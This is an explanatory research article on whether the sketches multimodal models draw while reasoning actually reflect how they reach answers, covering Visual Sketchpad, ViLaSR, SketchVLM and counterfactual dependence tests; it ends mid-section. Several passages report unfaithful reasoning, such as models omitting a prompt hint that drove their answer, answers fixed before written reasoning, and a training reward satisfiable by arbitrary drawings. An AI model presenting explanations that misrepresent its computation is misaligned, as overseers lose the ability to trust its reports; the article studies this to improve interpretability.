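# Visual Sketches as Reasoning Steps in Multimodal Models, and What They Reveal About the Reasoning

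## What an intermediate sketch is and what it could reveal

An intermediate sketch is a picture, or a set of marks on a picture, that an AI model produces between receiving a question and giving its final answer. The model may add a line to a geometry diagram, for example, or draw a route through a maze. Researchers build such systems mainly to raise accuracy on problems of space and shape, but many also say the drawings make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says that generated pictures improve interpretability as well as reasoning, and *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) presents its sketches as a transparent view of internal reasoning steps. Whether a sketch gives such a view depends on how the model made it and what the model did with it afterwards.

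### How a model reads an image and writes an answer

Most of these systems start from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. Its core is a language model, which works on vectors (lists of numbers). The language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. In the common design, a network called a vision encoder turns the image into $n_v$ vectors of $d_v$ numbers each, roughly one vector for each small patch of the image. A second network, the connector, converts each of these vectors to the length $d_h$ that the language model uses for its token vectors. The language model then processes the image and token vectors as one sequence. It never receives the pixels, so it cannot recover a detail that the encoder misses, such as a thin wall.

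The sequence passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, called its hidden state, into which the model mixes information from other tokens. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, then picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. It therefore writes an answer one token at a time, and each new token can draw on the image, the question and everything the model has already written.

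In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model first writes that the hypotenuse is 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Once "13" is in the text, the model can use it when generating later tokens, which is why writing out steps often improves accuracy.

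A model that writes out reasoning steps can still take its answer directly from the question, which stays in its input. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) writes the two routes as P → C → A, from prompt through chain-of-thought to answer, and P → A, from prompt directly to answer. If the model takes the direct route, the written steps may read well and match the answer while contributing nothing to it. The direct route is still available in interleaved reasoning, where pictures replace some of the written steps.

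### Three places a picture can come from

One example is a maze on a three-by-three grid. The start is the bottom-left cell, exit A is the top-right cell, and exit B is the bottom-right cell. Walls enclose B on every side. A single corridor leads from the start two cells up and then two cells right, to A. The question is which exit a walker can reach.

A model that draws with code or coordinates produces text. If each maze cell is 100 pixels wide and counting starts at the lower left corner, it might write "line from (50, 50) to (50, 250)" and "line from (50, 250) to (250, 250)". An ordinary program then renders these instructions as two lines on top of the unaltered maze. *SketchVLM* (Collins, Bolton and colleagues, 2026) prompts existing models to draw in this way. In *Visual SKETCHPAD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the model writes Python code and then receives the resulting image. In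 SketchVLM's single-turn mode, however, the model writes all its strokes and its answer in one output, so it never receives the drawing and can use only its own list of coordinates.

A unified model, which can generate images as well as read them, would instead draw a new picture of the maze at each step. It might write "go up two cells", generate a picture with a marker in the top-left cell, write "go right two cells", and generate another with the marker on A. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026) describes the cycle as thinking, planning a drawing, drawing it, and observing the result. Some unified models generate an image token by token, much as they write words; others use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Either way, the model redraws every wall and may get any of them wrong. Collins and colleagues saw the image editor Nano Banana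 Pro remove ledges from physics puzzles when the task was only to annotate the puzzles.

In Li and colleagues' formulation, such a model samples its next text step $z_{i+1}$ from $P(z_{i+1} \mid x, z_1, v_1, \ldots, z_i, v_i)$, where $x$ is the original question with its image, the $z$ are text steps and the $v$ are generated pictures. The latest picture can therefore influence the next step, but it may not, because the model can also draw on $x$.

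The remaining and least direct source is latent tokens, continuous vectors that the model feeds back to itself as reasoning steps without turning them into words or pixels. For the maze, the model would produce a series of these vectors and continue from them to its answer. A separate network, the decoder, can render them as a line drawing of the maze, as in *Latent Sketchpad*, but the model proceeds in the same way whether or not anyone runs the decoder. A person therefore sees the decoder's rendering of the step, which could be neater or worse than the step itself.

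The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) divides the field differently, into fixed tools, code that the model writes, and images that it generates internally. These categories are ordered by the model's increasing independence. The origin of the image matters more for inspecting the reasoning, because it determines whether there are exact coordinates, new pixels, or a decoder's output to check.

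The use of intermediate sketches is inspired by how people draw when they reason. Hu and colleagues point to the auxiliary lines people add in geometry and to the way sketching relieves limited working memory. This is a good reason to try the method, but it isn't evidence that a model uses its drawings as people use theirs.

### What "more interpretable" can mean

Research on written explanations faced the same ambiguity earlier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized papers for conflating how readable an explanation is, how convincing it is and how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They also warned that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Barez and colleagues later classified 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought and found that 217 still based central claims on the assumption that the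 written steps accurately describe the model's computation. It helps to consider claims about sketches one at a time.

*Readability* is how easily a person or a judge model can tell what a sketch shows. A crisp line from the start to A is readable even if the model then answers B or drew the line at random. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings should not be part of any test of faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Text explanations can also be readable without being fully faithful. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. The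 explanation was clear and arithmetically correct, but it left out this part of the computation.

*Agreement* is whether the answer a reader would infer from the sketch matches the answer the model states. Collins and colleagues measure it by having a judge model infer an answer from the annotations alone. Across two falling-ball tasks and a maze task, the inferred answer matched the stated one in 95.5% of cases for GPT-5 and 94.2% for Gemini-3-Pro. They describe such annotations as more "faithful" to the stated answer, which is fair, but the word here covers only the match between two outputs. A sketch can agree with the answer without being a good drawing. In the small maze, a blot on exit A would be enough to match a stated answer of A. When a judge scored the same annotations for plausibility and clarity on a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5 averaged only 2.26, against 3.70 for Gemini-3-Pro.

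Suppose that a model picks exit A before it draws anything, perhaps because the exit was usually at the top right in its training mazes. It then draws a line to A and answers "A". On another maze, the same habit leads it to draw a line through a wall to the wrong exit and name that exit. Over a thousand mazes, its drawings always match its answers, yet blanking out every drawing changes none of the answers. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the corresponding point about text, that observation alone cannot show whether a consistent chain is real step-by-step reasoning or a story made up afterwards.

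Language models seem to settle on some answers before they write out any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a linear probe to predict five small models' final yes-or-no answers from their hidden states at the last token before the reasoning began. On three of four tasks, the probe's AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was mostly above 0.9. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most, it was between 0.69 and 0.88. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction also flipped answers more often than pushing them equally hard in unrelated directions.

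*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in much larger models. On questions that mostly test recall, DeepSeek-R1's final answer could be read from its internal states long before its text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became readable from the internal states and the text at almost the same pace. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that even a strong early readout of the final answer does not show when the model committed to it. All three studies concern text-only reasoning. If the pattern carries over to sketches, agreement would be least informative on easy tasks such as a nine-cell maze.

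*Dependence* is whether the answer changes when someone changes the sketch and keeps everything before it fixed. In the maze example, the test is to replace the line to A with a line to B, without changing the question or earlier text, and see whether the answer changes. Dependence doesn't require readability or agreement. For example, a model might have learned to treat a stray dot in one corner of its drawing as a sign for A. If the drawing also had a line to B, a reader would ignore the dot and expect B, but the model would answer A.

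Dependence also differs from *usefulness*, which is whether having the sketch raises accuracy. Cox and colleagues give an example from text, a task of spotting anachronisms. Written reasoning raised accuracy by at most about four percentage points in four of their five models, and lowered it by about ten points in one of those four. When the researchers replaced correct reasoning with a misleading version, all five models changed their answers more than half the time; when they replaced it with an ellipsis, at most a fifth of the answers changed. So a model may not need its reasoning and still follow bad reasoning that someone supplies, and a test that only blanks the sketch could miss this. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compared unified models that answered directly with the same models when they had to generate a picture first, and found that drawing first often lowered accuracy. The paper attributes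 this to flawed pictures misleading the next step. If so, those answers depended on the sketches even though the sketches made them less accurate.

*Faithfulness* is whether the sketch correctly represents the process that produced the answer. An answer can depend on an unfaithful sketch. For example, if the maze prompt mentions that a colleague thinks the exit is B, the model might draw a line through the wall to B and read its answer off the end of the line. If that line were replaced with one to A, the model would answer A. The sketch is readable, agrees with the answer and influences it, but it shows a search for a route that never took place and omits the remark that led the model to choose B. Written reasoning is often unfaithful in the same way. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which the prompt suggested an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases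 and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

A picture can also be a correct record of a computation without being a step in it. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) asked unified models on which continent the biggest land animal lives. The models answered "Africa" and never wrote "elephant". The researchers then passed the hidden state at the word "animal" to the model's own image generator and got a picture of an elephant. If the model did use "elephant" to get from the question to "Africa", the picture correctly records that middle step. But it isn't an intermediate sketch, because the researchers produced it and the model did not use it.

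Explanations written after an answer, too late to influence it, can even be a better guide to what did than reasoning written before it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed single objects from photographs and checked whether the text explanations of eight models mentioned the objects whose removal shifted the answer most. The correlation between mention and shift averaged 0.303 and 0.264 on the two datasets for explanations written after the answer, and 0.200 and 0.129 for reasoning written before it. The test compares explanations with the models' behaviour, not their internal workings, so it gives only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

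Some researchers would not separate the two properties. Barez and colleagues make causal dependence one of four conditions for a faithful chain-of-thought, along with causal relevance of the steps, completeness and soundness. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because anyone who presents a sketch as a step in the reasoning is claiming that the model used it, and that claim is false if the answer does not depend on the sketch. Someone who offers a picture only as a readout of the model's state makes no such claim. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, because every explanation simplifies. A sketch may be accurate enough on one kind of maze and poor on another.

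The term "visual faithfulness" can cause confusion because, in work on vision-language models, it often means that an output matches the input image. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) uses it for whether the statements about the image in a written chain of reasoning are true of that image. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (2026) has a judge rate, from 1 to 10, how well a generated picture represents the picture in the problem. Both methods check perception and don't show how the model reached its answer. A model that picked A because it tends to pick A could still describe every wall of the maze correctly and get full marks.

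## Sketches drawn with code or coordinates

An early system for drawing with code was Visual Sketchpad, which Hu and colleagues built in 2024 around GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, without any further training. The prompt describes a set of Python functions, and the model then works in rounds. At round $t$ it has a context $c_t$, which contains the question and everything produced so far. It writes a thought $p_t$, saying what to draw and why, and an action $a_t$, a program that draws it. The system runs the program and returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, usually the new picture. The next context is the old one with these three items added:

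$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, p_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The rounds stop when the model gives an answer instead of another program.

Hu and colleagues give the example of proving that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°. If the corners are A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (1, 3), the thought is to add a line through C parallel to AB. The action is a line of plotting code that joins (−1, 3) to (4, 3). The observation is the same triangle with a horizontal line through its top corner. The three angles under that line at C add up to 180°. The middle one is the triangle's angle at C. The left one equals the angle at A and the right one equals the angle at B, because they are alternate angles between parallel lines. On a textbook problem that asks for an angle EIC, the model also planned to add a parallel line, in this case a line IX parallel to BD.

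### What the early gains came from

In geometry, Visual Sketchpad gives the model the diagram's plotting code along with the diagram, since the model needs code to edit. The code contains coordinates. In the triangle above, they show that side BC falls 3 units while moving 3 units across, so the model could work out that the angle at B is 45° without looking at the picture. In the other mathematical tasks, the sketch also restates what the model already has as text: a formula, a table of connections between the points of a graph, or a chess position in standard notation.

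Accuracy, in percent, still rose on nearly every task:

| Task | GPT-4 Turbo | with Sketchpad | GPT-4o | with Sketchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 37.5 | 45.8 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| Maximum flow through a network | 32.8 | 96.8 | 25.0 | 66.3 |
| Whether two graphs have the same structure | 62.5 | 97.6 | 50.8 | 65.3 |
| Whether a path joins two points of a graph | 66.0 | 97.6 | 96.1 | 98.4 |
| Convex or concave function | 57.0 | 77.3 | 87.2 | 94.9 |
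| Even or odd function | 80.5 | 71.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 |
| Winner of a chess game | 50.4 | 64.2 | 61.1 | 64.6 |

The gains average 23.4 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 12.0 for GPT-4o. (Hu and colleagues give the second figure as 12.7 in one place and 11.2 in another.) The largest gains are on graph problems, where it is also hardest to attribute them to the picture. Networkx, the Python library that draws the graphs, can also compute a maximum flow or find a path, so a program could supply the answer as well as a drawing. The table shows that the whole loop helped these two models, but it doesn't separate the effect of the picture from that of the code or the extra rounds of work.

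A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the picture. Hu and colleagues took the last sketch GPT-4o had made for each problem and gave it to LLaVA-NeXT, a weaker open model that had not written the code. The 13-billion-parameter version's scores rose from 11.1% to 22.2% on geometry and from 5.8% to 36.7% on chess, but did not improve on convexity (50.4% to 50.0%). The 34-billion version gained 13.3 points on maximum flow and less than half a point on chess. The drawings therefore carry information that a model can use, but this experiment does not establish whether GPT-4o itself used them.

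For photographs, the functions call specialist vision models, and the sketch is often those models' output. GPT-4o improved from 71.8% to 83.9% at judging which of two points is closer to the camera, mostly by calling a depth-estimation model that returns a coloured map. The map shows the specialist's estimate of the scene and reveals nothing about GPT-4o's own reasoning except that it asked for a map. The log of these calls can still be informative. In one published log, the model had to decide whether a red balloon was above or below a white one. It ran an object detector and displayed the resulting picture, which had no boxes on it. In its next thought, the model noted that the detector had marked no balloons, and it switched to searching the image in overlapping windows. The program had not printed the list of boxes, so the model apparently learned of the failure by looking at the picture.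 This is one example, and the picture was a detector's output rather than a sketch the model had designed.

Hu and colleagues argue that Visual Sketchpad makes language models more interpretable because it elicits their reasoning in both language and sketches. They also found people drew the same auxiliary line as GPT-4o on 80% of the geometry problems. This is good evidence that the plans are sensible and that a person can follow them, but weak evidence of faithfulness, since a model could draw a sensible line and then calculate the angle from coordinates instead.

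*Whiteboard-of-Thought* (Menon, Zemel and Vondrick, 2024) applies a similar method to questions that contain no image, where it is harder to argue that the picture made no difference. GPT-4o writes drawing code for a question such as which lowercase letter is a circle with a line going down on its right (q), then receives the resulting picture and answers. One task was to read words in ASCII art, where typed characters form large letters. Accuracy was 27.2% with step-by-step text reasoning and 66.4% with the whiteboard method. All the successes with text alone came from two of the five styles, in which the word's own letters appear among the characters. In a style that imitates solid letters, accuracy rose from zero to 92.1%. How the model drew the characters also mattered, because using a fixed procedure to turn them directly into an image gave only 22.0%.

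The same method did badly where text already worked well. Drawing raised GPT-4o's accuracy at following directions on a hexagonal map from 8% to 61%, but lowered it on a square grid from 98% to 50%. Positions on a square grid are easy to track as pairs of numbers, and drawing replaced this procedure, which almost never failed.

Keeping the code, the picture and the answer separate also let Menon and colleagues trace errors. When the model got an ASCII digit wrong, they could check whether the code had crashed, the drawing was bad, or the model had misread a good drawing. Misreading was the most common cause. GPT-4o got only 80.8% right even on the handwritten digits used to make the ASCII versions, so better drawing alone would not have fixed most of its errors.

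### Training a model to draw

Visual Sketchpad and the whiteboard rely on a model that can already write good drawing code. In *Reinforcing Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models with Interwoven Thinking and Visual Drawing*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to draw with two operations, one for boxes and one for lines. Each operation specifies an image, coordinates and a label. A program draws the mark on a copy of the image and returns the copy, which the model can then draw on. When the researchers prompted the model to work this way before this training, it did worse than when it answered normally.

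Their system, ViLaSR, learns in three stages. It first imitates worked examples from a model ten times its size. It then trains on those of its own attempts that reached the right answer and redrew at least one labelled mark differently along the way, which is meant to teach self-correction. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each question and training favours those with higher reward. The reward is

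$$S = \mathbb{1}(S_{\text{correct}} > 0)\,\bigl(S_{\text{correct}} + S_{\text{format}}\bigr)$$

The first factor is 1 if the answer earns any credit and 0 otherwise. On a multiple-choice question, $S_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for the right option. $S_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if every drawing instruction runs without error. A right answer scores 2 with valid drawings and 1 with a broken instruction, while a wrong answer scores 0. An attempt also scores 0 if a step before the answer contains no drawing or repeats an earlier one exactly.

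This reward doesn't depend on what the drawings show, so a model that solved the problem from the original image and put valid boxes in arbitrary places would receive the full reward. This kind of training teaches a model to draw and to answer correctly, but the answers may not depend much on the drawings.

ViLaSR scored 98.2% on a maze benchmark, up from 33.7% for the original model, which had none of this training. Gains on four other benchmarks were between 3.3 and 12.7 points. These gains combine the effects of drawing and of practice on spatial questions. SpaceR, a model of the same size that trained on video questions and reasons only in text, scored 43.5 on the video benchmark VSI-Bench, compared with 45.4 for ViLaSR.

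One ablation by Wu and colleagues (an experiment that leaves out a component) suggests that accuracy was not very sensitive to the drawings. Without the self-correction stage, the final model drew 85% fewer boxes and 70.5% more lines on VSI-Bench, and it almost stopped redrawing labelled marks. Yet no subtask score changed by more than 2.1 points, and the average over the eight subtasks hardly changed. Wu and colleagues interpret the small losses on distance and room size as evidence that redrawing helps with precise measurement. But scores on route planning and relative direction rose by about as much, so it seems safer to say that two quite different styles of drawing led to about the same accuracy. Because the ablation compares two separately trained models, it does not test whether either model's answers depend on its sketches.

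The skill also failed to transfer. Collins and colleagues gave ViLaSR a maze task in which it had to judge whether a proposed path was valid. It scored 50.8%, where guessing gives 50%, although it had scored almost perfectly on the mazes it was trained for. On two tests of where a falling ball will land, it scored 37.0% and 35.9%, where guessing gives 33.3% and 25%. ViLaSR is much smaller than the models that did well on these tests, and it always draws, so there is no score without drawing to compare against. The results therefore can't show whether its sketches or its general ability caused the low scores.

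### Strokes laid over the image

Collins and colleagues' own system, SketchVLM, goes back to prompting, but with stronger models. It can first add a ruler of numbers along the left and bottom edges of the image, so that the model can refer to positions. It then gives the model a long instruction on how to write strokes. Each stroke is a short block of text between tags, with a name, a list of points, and a number from 0 to 1 for each point to mark how far along the stroke it lies. Finally, an ordinary program turns the strokes into an SVG layer, a vector drawing on top of the image that a user can edit or remove.

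In a published example, the model must predict which of three buckets a ball will reach. It writes five strokes and then the answer, 3. A stroke named "drop_1" runs from (350, 400) through (325, 470) to (300, 540), where the second coordinate increases downwards. Most of the strokes after it start exactly where the previous one ended. The last ends at (730, 950), low and to the right.

If a stroke has two points, the program joins them with a straight line. If it has more, the program fits a smooth cubic Bézier curve, whose shape depends on four control points $P_0, \ldots, P_3$:

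$$B(t) = (1-t)^3P_0 + 3(1-t)^2t\,P_1 + 3(1-t)t^2P_2 + t^3P_3$$

The fitting program chooses the control points that minimize the squared distances between the curve and the points the model wrote. The program partly determines the path between those points, so the curve could clip the corner of a wall even if every point was clear of it.

In a connect-the-dots task, the ruler cut GPT-5's median error from 110.5 pixels to 40.1 but raised Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's from 4.6 to 33.2. Gemini normally gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and Collins and colleagues suspect that using a different scale made it less accurate. They therefore used the ruler only for GPT-5.

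### Accuracy with and without sketching

Collins and colleagues report that SketchVLM improves accuracy by up to 28.5 points. That figure compares it with other sketching systems, including ViLaSR. Against the same model answering without a sketch, the differences are much smaller:

| Task | Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | with sketching | GPT-5 | with sketching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPCT (where a ball lands, hand-made images) | 89.3 | 96.0 | 63.5 | 70.0 |
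| Ball Drop (where a ball lands, simulated) | 83.8 | 79.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |
| Maze (is the path valid?) | 99.3 | 98.0 | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| Counting objects | 93.0 | 94.5 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Labelling parts of an object | 64.1 | 60.3 | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| Drawing boxes around objects | 63.1 | 58.8 | 22.4 | 18.7 |

The last row gives average precision, which counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The other rows give accuracy in percent. Over the first four tasks, sketching added an average of 0.7 points for Gemini and 3.2 for GPT-5.

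VPCT and Ball Drop test nearly the same skill, yet sketching raised Gemini's score on VPCT by 6.7 points and lowered it on Ball Drop by 4.1. Part of this difference may be noise, since VPCT has only 100 images and Ball Drop scores vary by about 3 points between runs. Still, sketching also lowered the Ball Drop scores of the open model Kimi K3 by 6 points and of Qwen3.5-397B by 8. These results give little support to the idea that drawing the ball's path helps a strong model predict it.

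For GPT-5 the table has a further complication, because the sketching condition includes the ruler and the plain condition does not. A separate set of runs takes the two apart:

| What GPT-5 received | VPCT | Ball Drop | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 63.5 | 66.0 | 92.3 |
| Image and ruler | 67.0 | 67.2 | 98.0 |
| Image, told to sketch | 59.0 | 63.1 | 88.7 |
| Image and ruler, told to sketch | 70.0 | 68.5 | 92.8 |
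| The same, one stroke per turn | 68.0 | 63.1 | 82.1 |

Sketching without the ruler made GPT-5 worse on all three tasks. When GPT-5 had the ruler both with and without sketching, sketching raised its score by 3.0 points on VPCT and 1.3 on Ball Drop but lowered it by 5.2 on mazes. More than half of the apparent gain on VPCT could have come from the ruler alone.

Sketching looks most promising for counting, where the model puts a numbered marker on each object, but the effect still depends on the model. Gemma-4-31B rose from 36.3% to 55.1% and Kimi K3 from 86.2% to 93.7%, but Qwen3.5-397B fell from 74.3% to 58.2%. GPT-5 got 75.4% of the counts right, but its markers scored only 51.0% for landing on the right objects. This suggests that the markers could help by keeping a running tally. If the model writes "1", "2", "3" as it goes, the last number is its count, wherever the markers end up. The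 numbering would then be part of the reasoning, and the positions would matter much less, even though they are what a user sees.

### Whether the model gains by seeing its drawing

All the SketchVLM scores so far, apart from the last row for GPT-5, come from single-turn mode, in which the model never receives its drawing. In multi-turn mode, the model writes one stroke at a time. Before each new stroke, it receives the text of all earlier strokes and the image with those strokes drawn on it, so it can notice mistakes such as a line that runs through a wall. Gemini still fell from 96.0% to 80.0% on VPCT and stayed level on Ball Drop and mazes. GPT-5 did worse on all three tasks, losing more than 10 points on mazes. The multi-turn runs also needed about six times as many turns. Because multi-turn mode also makes the model draw in separate steps, these results don't prove that the pictures were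 useless, but they do show that a model can reach its best scores on these tasks without seeing what it drew.

In another experiment, Collins and colleagues still showed Gemini the picture of its earlier strokes but withheld their coordinates. The drawings got worse. The model often redrew existing strokes, and it failed to join new strokes to the old path. So it had been relying on the written coordinates to continue its drawing, and the picture was a poor substitute for them. The evidence consists of example drawings and concerns their quality, not the final answers. Withholding the picture and keeping the coordinates would better test whether the picture contributes anything.

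Written positions can apparently help by themselves. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) trains the small model Gemma3-4B to insert points or boxes into its written reasoning whenever it refers to an object. The trained model did better on counting and spatial benchmarks than a version trained to reason without positions. On the spatial benchmarks, it matched and sometimes beat a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family.

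### What a reader can check

Because the instructions are text, a reader doesn't have to judge the marks by eye. In the small maze described earlier, the first line ran from (50, 50) to (50, 250). If a wall ran from (0, 100) to (100, 100), a short program could find that the line crosses it at (50, 100). In the published ball example, the third stroke goes from (300, 540) to (390, 470), which means that the ball climbs 70 units before it falls again, so a reader can look for something in the image that would make it bounce.

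Drawing the marks on a separate layer also preserves the original image, so a user can switch them off and compare. When a system draws directly on an image, the marks can hide what the model or the user needs to see. Hu and colleagues tested an older technique that covers an image with coloured, numbered regions. GPT-4o's accuracy on finding small objects dropped from 66.0% to 49.0% when it saw only the covered version, and rose to 68.1% when it saw the original as well.

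These advantages help in checking whether a sketch is correct, but they help less in checking whether it is faithful. Faithfulness is also harder to check in the current models than in GPT-4o, because GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro generate reasoning text before their visible reply, and Collins and colleagues ran them with that reasoning on. A model may therefore have chosen bucket 3 before it wrote the first stroke.

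### What users of commercial models see

Researchers requested SketchVLM's drawings through a programming interface. Collins and colleagues say that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro answer questions about images in text alone by default. In their example, a user who wants to check a car's oil level gets a long written reply from ChatGPT, although a few labelled arrows on the photograph would be easier to follow. Newer models may behave differently.

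Wu and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 as a model that reasons with images, using operations such as zooming and cropping. A product could reason this way and still return only text, leaving the user no visual steps to inspect. If it did show a crop, the user could see where the model had looked, but not what it had concluded.

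## How to test whether an answer depends on a sketch

Scores with and without drawing, such as those Collins and colleagues report, measure how much drawing helps. They can't establish whether a particular answer came from the drawing, because a model that skips the drawing may also reason differently in other ways. To test dependence, a researcher lets the model work until it draws, replaces only the sketch, lets the model continue, and checks whether the answer changes.

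### Origins in text reasoning

Researchers first used such tests on written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) took the chain-of-thought of a 175-billion-parameter language model and cut it short, inserted a mistake, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots. The first two changes test whether the answer was already fixed before the model wrote the steps. Rewording tests whether the exact phrasing carries information that a reader would miss, and the dots test whether extra computing time alone improves the answer.

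In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of people own at least four. Another model changed the 24% to 20%. The model under test continued from the changed figure, got 6%, and chose 4.67% from the options instead of the correct 7.2%.

Dependence on the reasoning varied widely across the eight multiple-choice tasks. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. On logic questions from a civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except algebra. Rewording the reasoning lowered accuracy by almost nothing, and the dots did not raise it.

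### The routes from question to answer

Let $x$ be the question with its image, $z$ the text the model writes before it draws, $v$ the sketch and $y$ the answer. If the sketch is a step in the reasoning, the model follows the route

$$x \rightarrow z \rightarrow v \rightarrow y$$

As with written reasoning, $x$ also links directly to $y$. A link from $z$ to $y$ can bypass the sketch too. In the small maze, the model might write "up two cells, then right two, to A" before it draws, and then take the answer from that text, whatever the sketch shows.

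*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar graph for models that zoom in on parts of an image, so the visual step is a crop rather than a drawing. The graph separates the crop's effect on the answer from the direct effect of requesting it. For example, a model that asks to zoom in on a glove to confirm that it is rubber may become more confident in "rubber" even if the crop shows something else.

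In the notation of causal inference, $do(v = v')$ means the researcher sets the sketch to $v'$, whatever the model would have drawn. Since $x$ and $z$ stay the same, any difference in $y$ must come from the new sketch or from random sampling. The model has to write any text after the sketch again, because part of the effect may pass through that text and the old text may describe the old sketch. For this reason, Wang and colleagues considered but rejected replaying recorded runs with different images.

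### Ways to change a sketch

Most of the changes below come from *Sketch, Don't Paint* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which tests unified models that generate whole pictures. The plausible wrong picture comes from *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026), where a separate program follows the model's instructions to draw on the image.

| Change | What the model receives in place of its sketch | What the comparison isolates |
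|---|---|---|
| Omit the sketch | Nothing | The whole drawing step, including its extra computation |
| Blank it | A plain grey picture | The content of the sketch |
| Replace it with noise | Random pixels | The content, plus any disruption that the noise causes |
| Copy the input image | An ordinary picture with no new marks | What the model added to the image |
| Return a plausible wrong picture | A normal-looking sketch with misleading content | Whether the model follows the content |
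| Redraw from a new random seed | Another sketch by the same model | How much answers vary without any corruption |

These changes are most informative in pairs. If omitting the sketch lowers accuracy but blanking it does not, the benefit probably came from the extra step rather than the picture. If a copy of the input image works as well as the real sketch, the model may only have needed to process the image again.

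Yan and colleagues add a condition in which the model writes its drawing instructions but gets no picture back. The model can still benefit from planning the drawing, so comparing this condition with normal drawing shows what the rendered picture adds. They test dependence separately, by giving the model the wrong picture. A model may gain nothing from its real sketches and still do worse with wrong ones, as GPT-5.5 did.

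Lu and colleagues call sketches "causal" if omitting them lowers accuracy, "harmful" if omitting them raises it, and "decorative" if accuracy does not change significantly. Because these labels are based on accuracy, they reflect whether sketches are useful more than whether answers depend on them. "Decorative" sketches may still change many answers if they correct about as many as they spoil.

### Measuring the effect on accuracy

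The simplest measure is the average treatment effect. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over all questions. Then

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[c \mid do(v = v')] - \mathbb{E}[c \mid do(v = v_{\text{real}})]$$

If accuracy is 70% with the real sketches and 50% with the corrupted ones, the effect is −20 percentage points.

For models that reason with zoomed crops, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, compare the effect of corrupting the text with that of corrupting the pictures. If $z$ now stands for all the text steps, and $z'$ and $v'$ for the corrupted versions, the textual effect (TE) and visual effect (VE) are

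$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[c \mid do(z = z'), v] - \mathbb{E}[c \mid z, v]$$

$$\text{VE} = \mathbb{E}[c \mid do(v = v'), z] - \mathbb{E}[c \mid z, v]$$

Liu and colleagues found that corrupting the text had a much larger effect than corrupting the pictures in two existing models. To corrupt the text, they had GPT-4o insert a mistake that supports one of the wrong options. To corrupt the pictures, they used a crop from the wrong part of the image, which removes evidence but usually doesn't favour a particular wrong answer. This could explain part of the difference, even in a model that relies equally on text and pictures. They also held all the text fixed when measuring the visual effect, so they missed any influence a crop had on text the model wrote later. They describe the analysis as a diagnostic probe, not as strict causal identification.

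### Visual Evidence Gain

Accuracy changes only when a model switches its answer. Wang and colleagues designed Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) to pick up smaller shifts in preference. It uses the gap between the probability of the correct option, $y^*$, and that of the strongest wrong option:

$$g = P(y^*) - \max_{k \neq y^*} P(k)$$

The gap runs from −1 to 1. The researchers measure it before the picture arrives, after the real picture, and after a counterfactual picture, with the same preceding text each time. VEG is the gain after the real picture minus the gain after the counterfactual one:

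$$\text{VEG} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{cf}} - g_{\text{before}})$$

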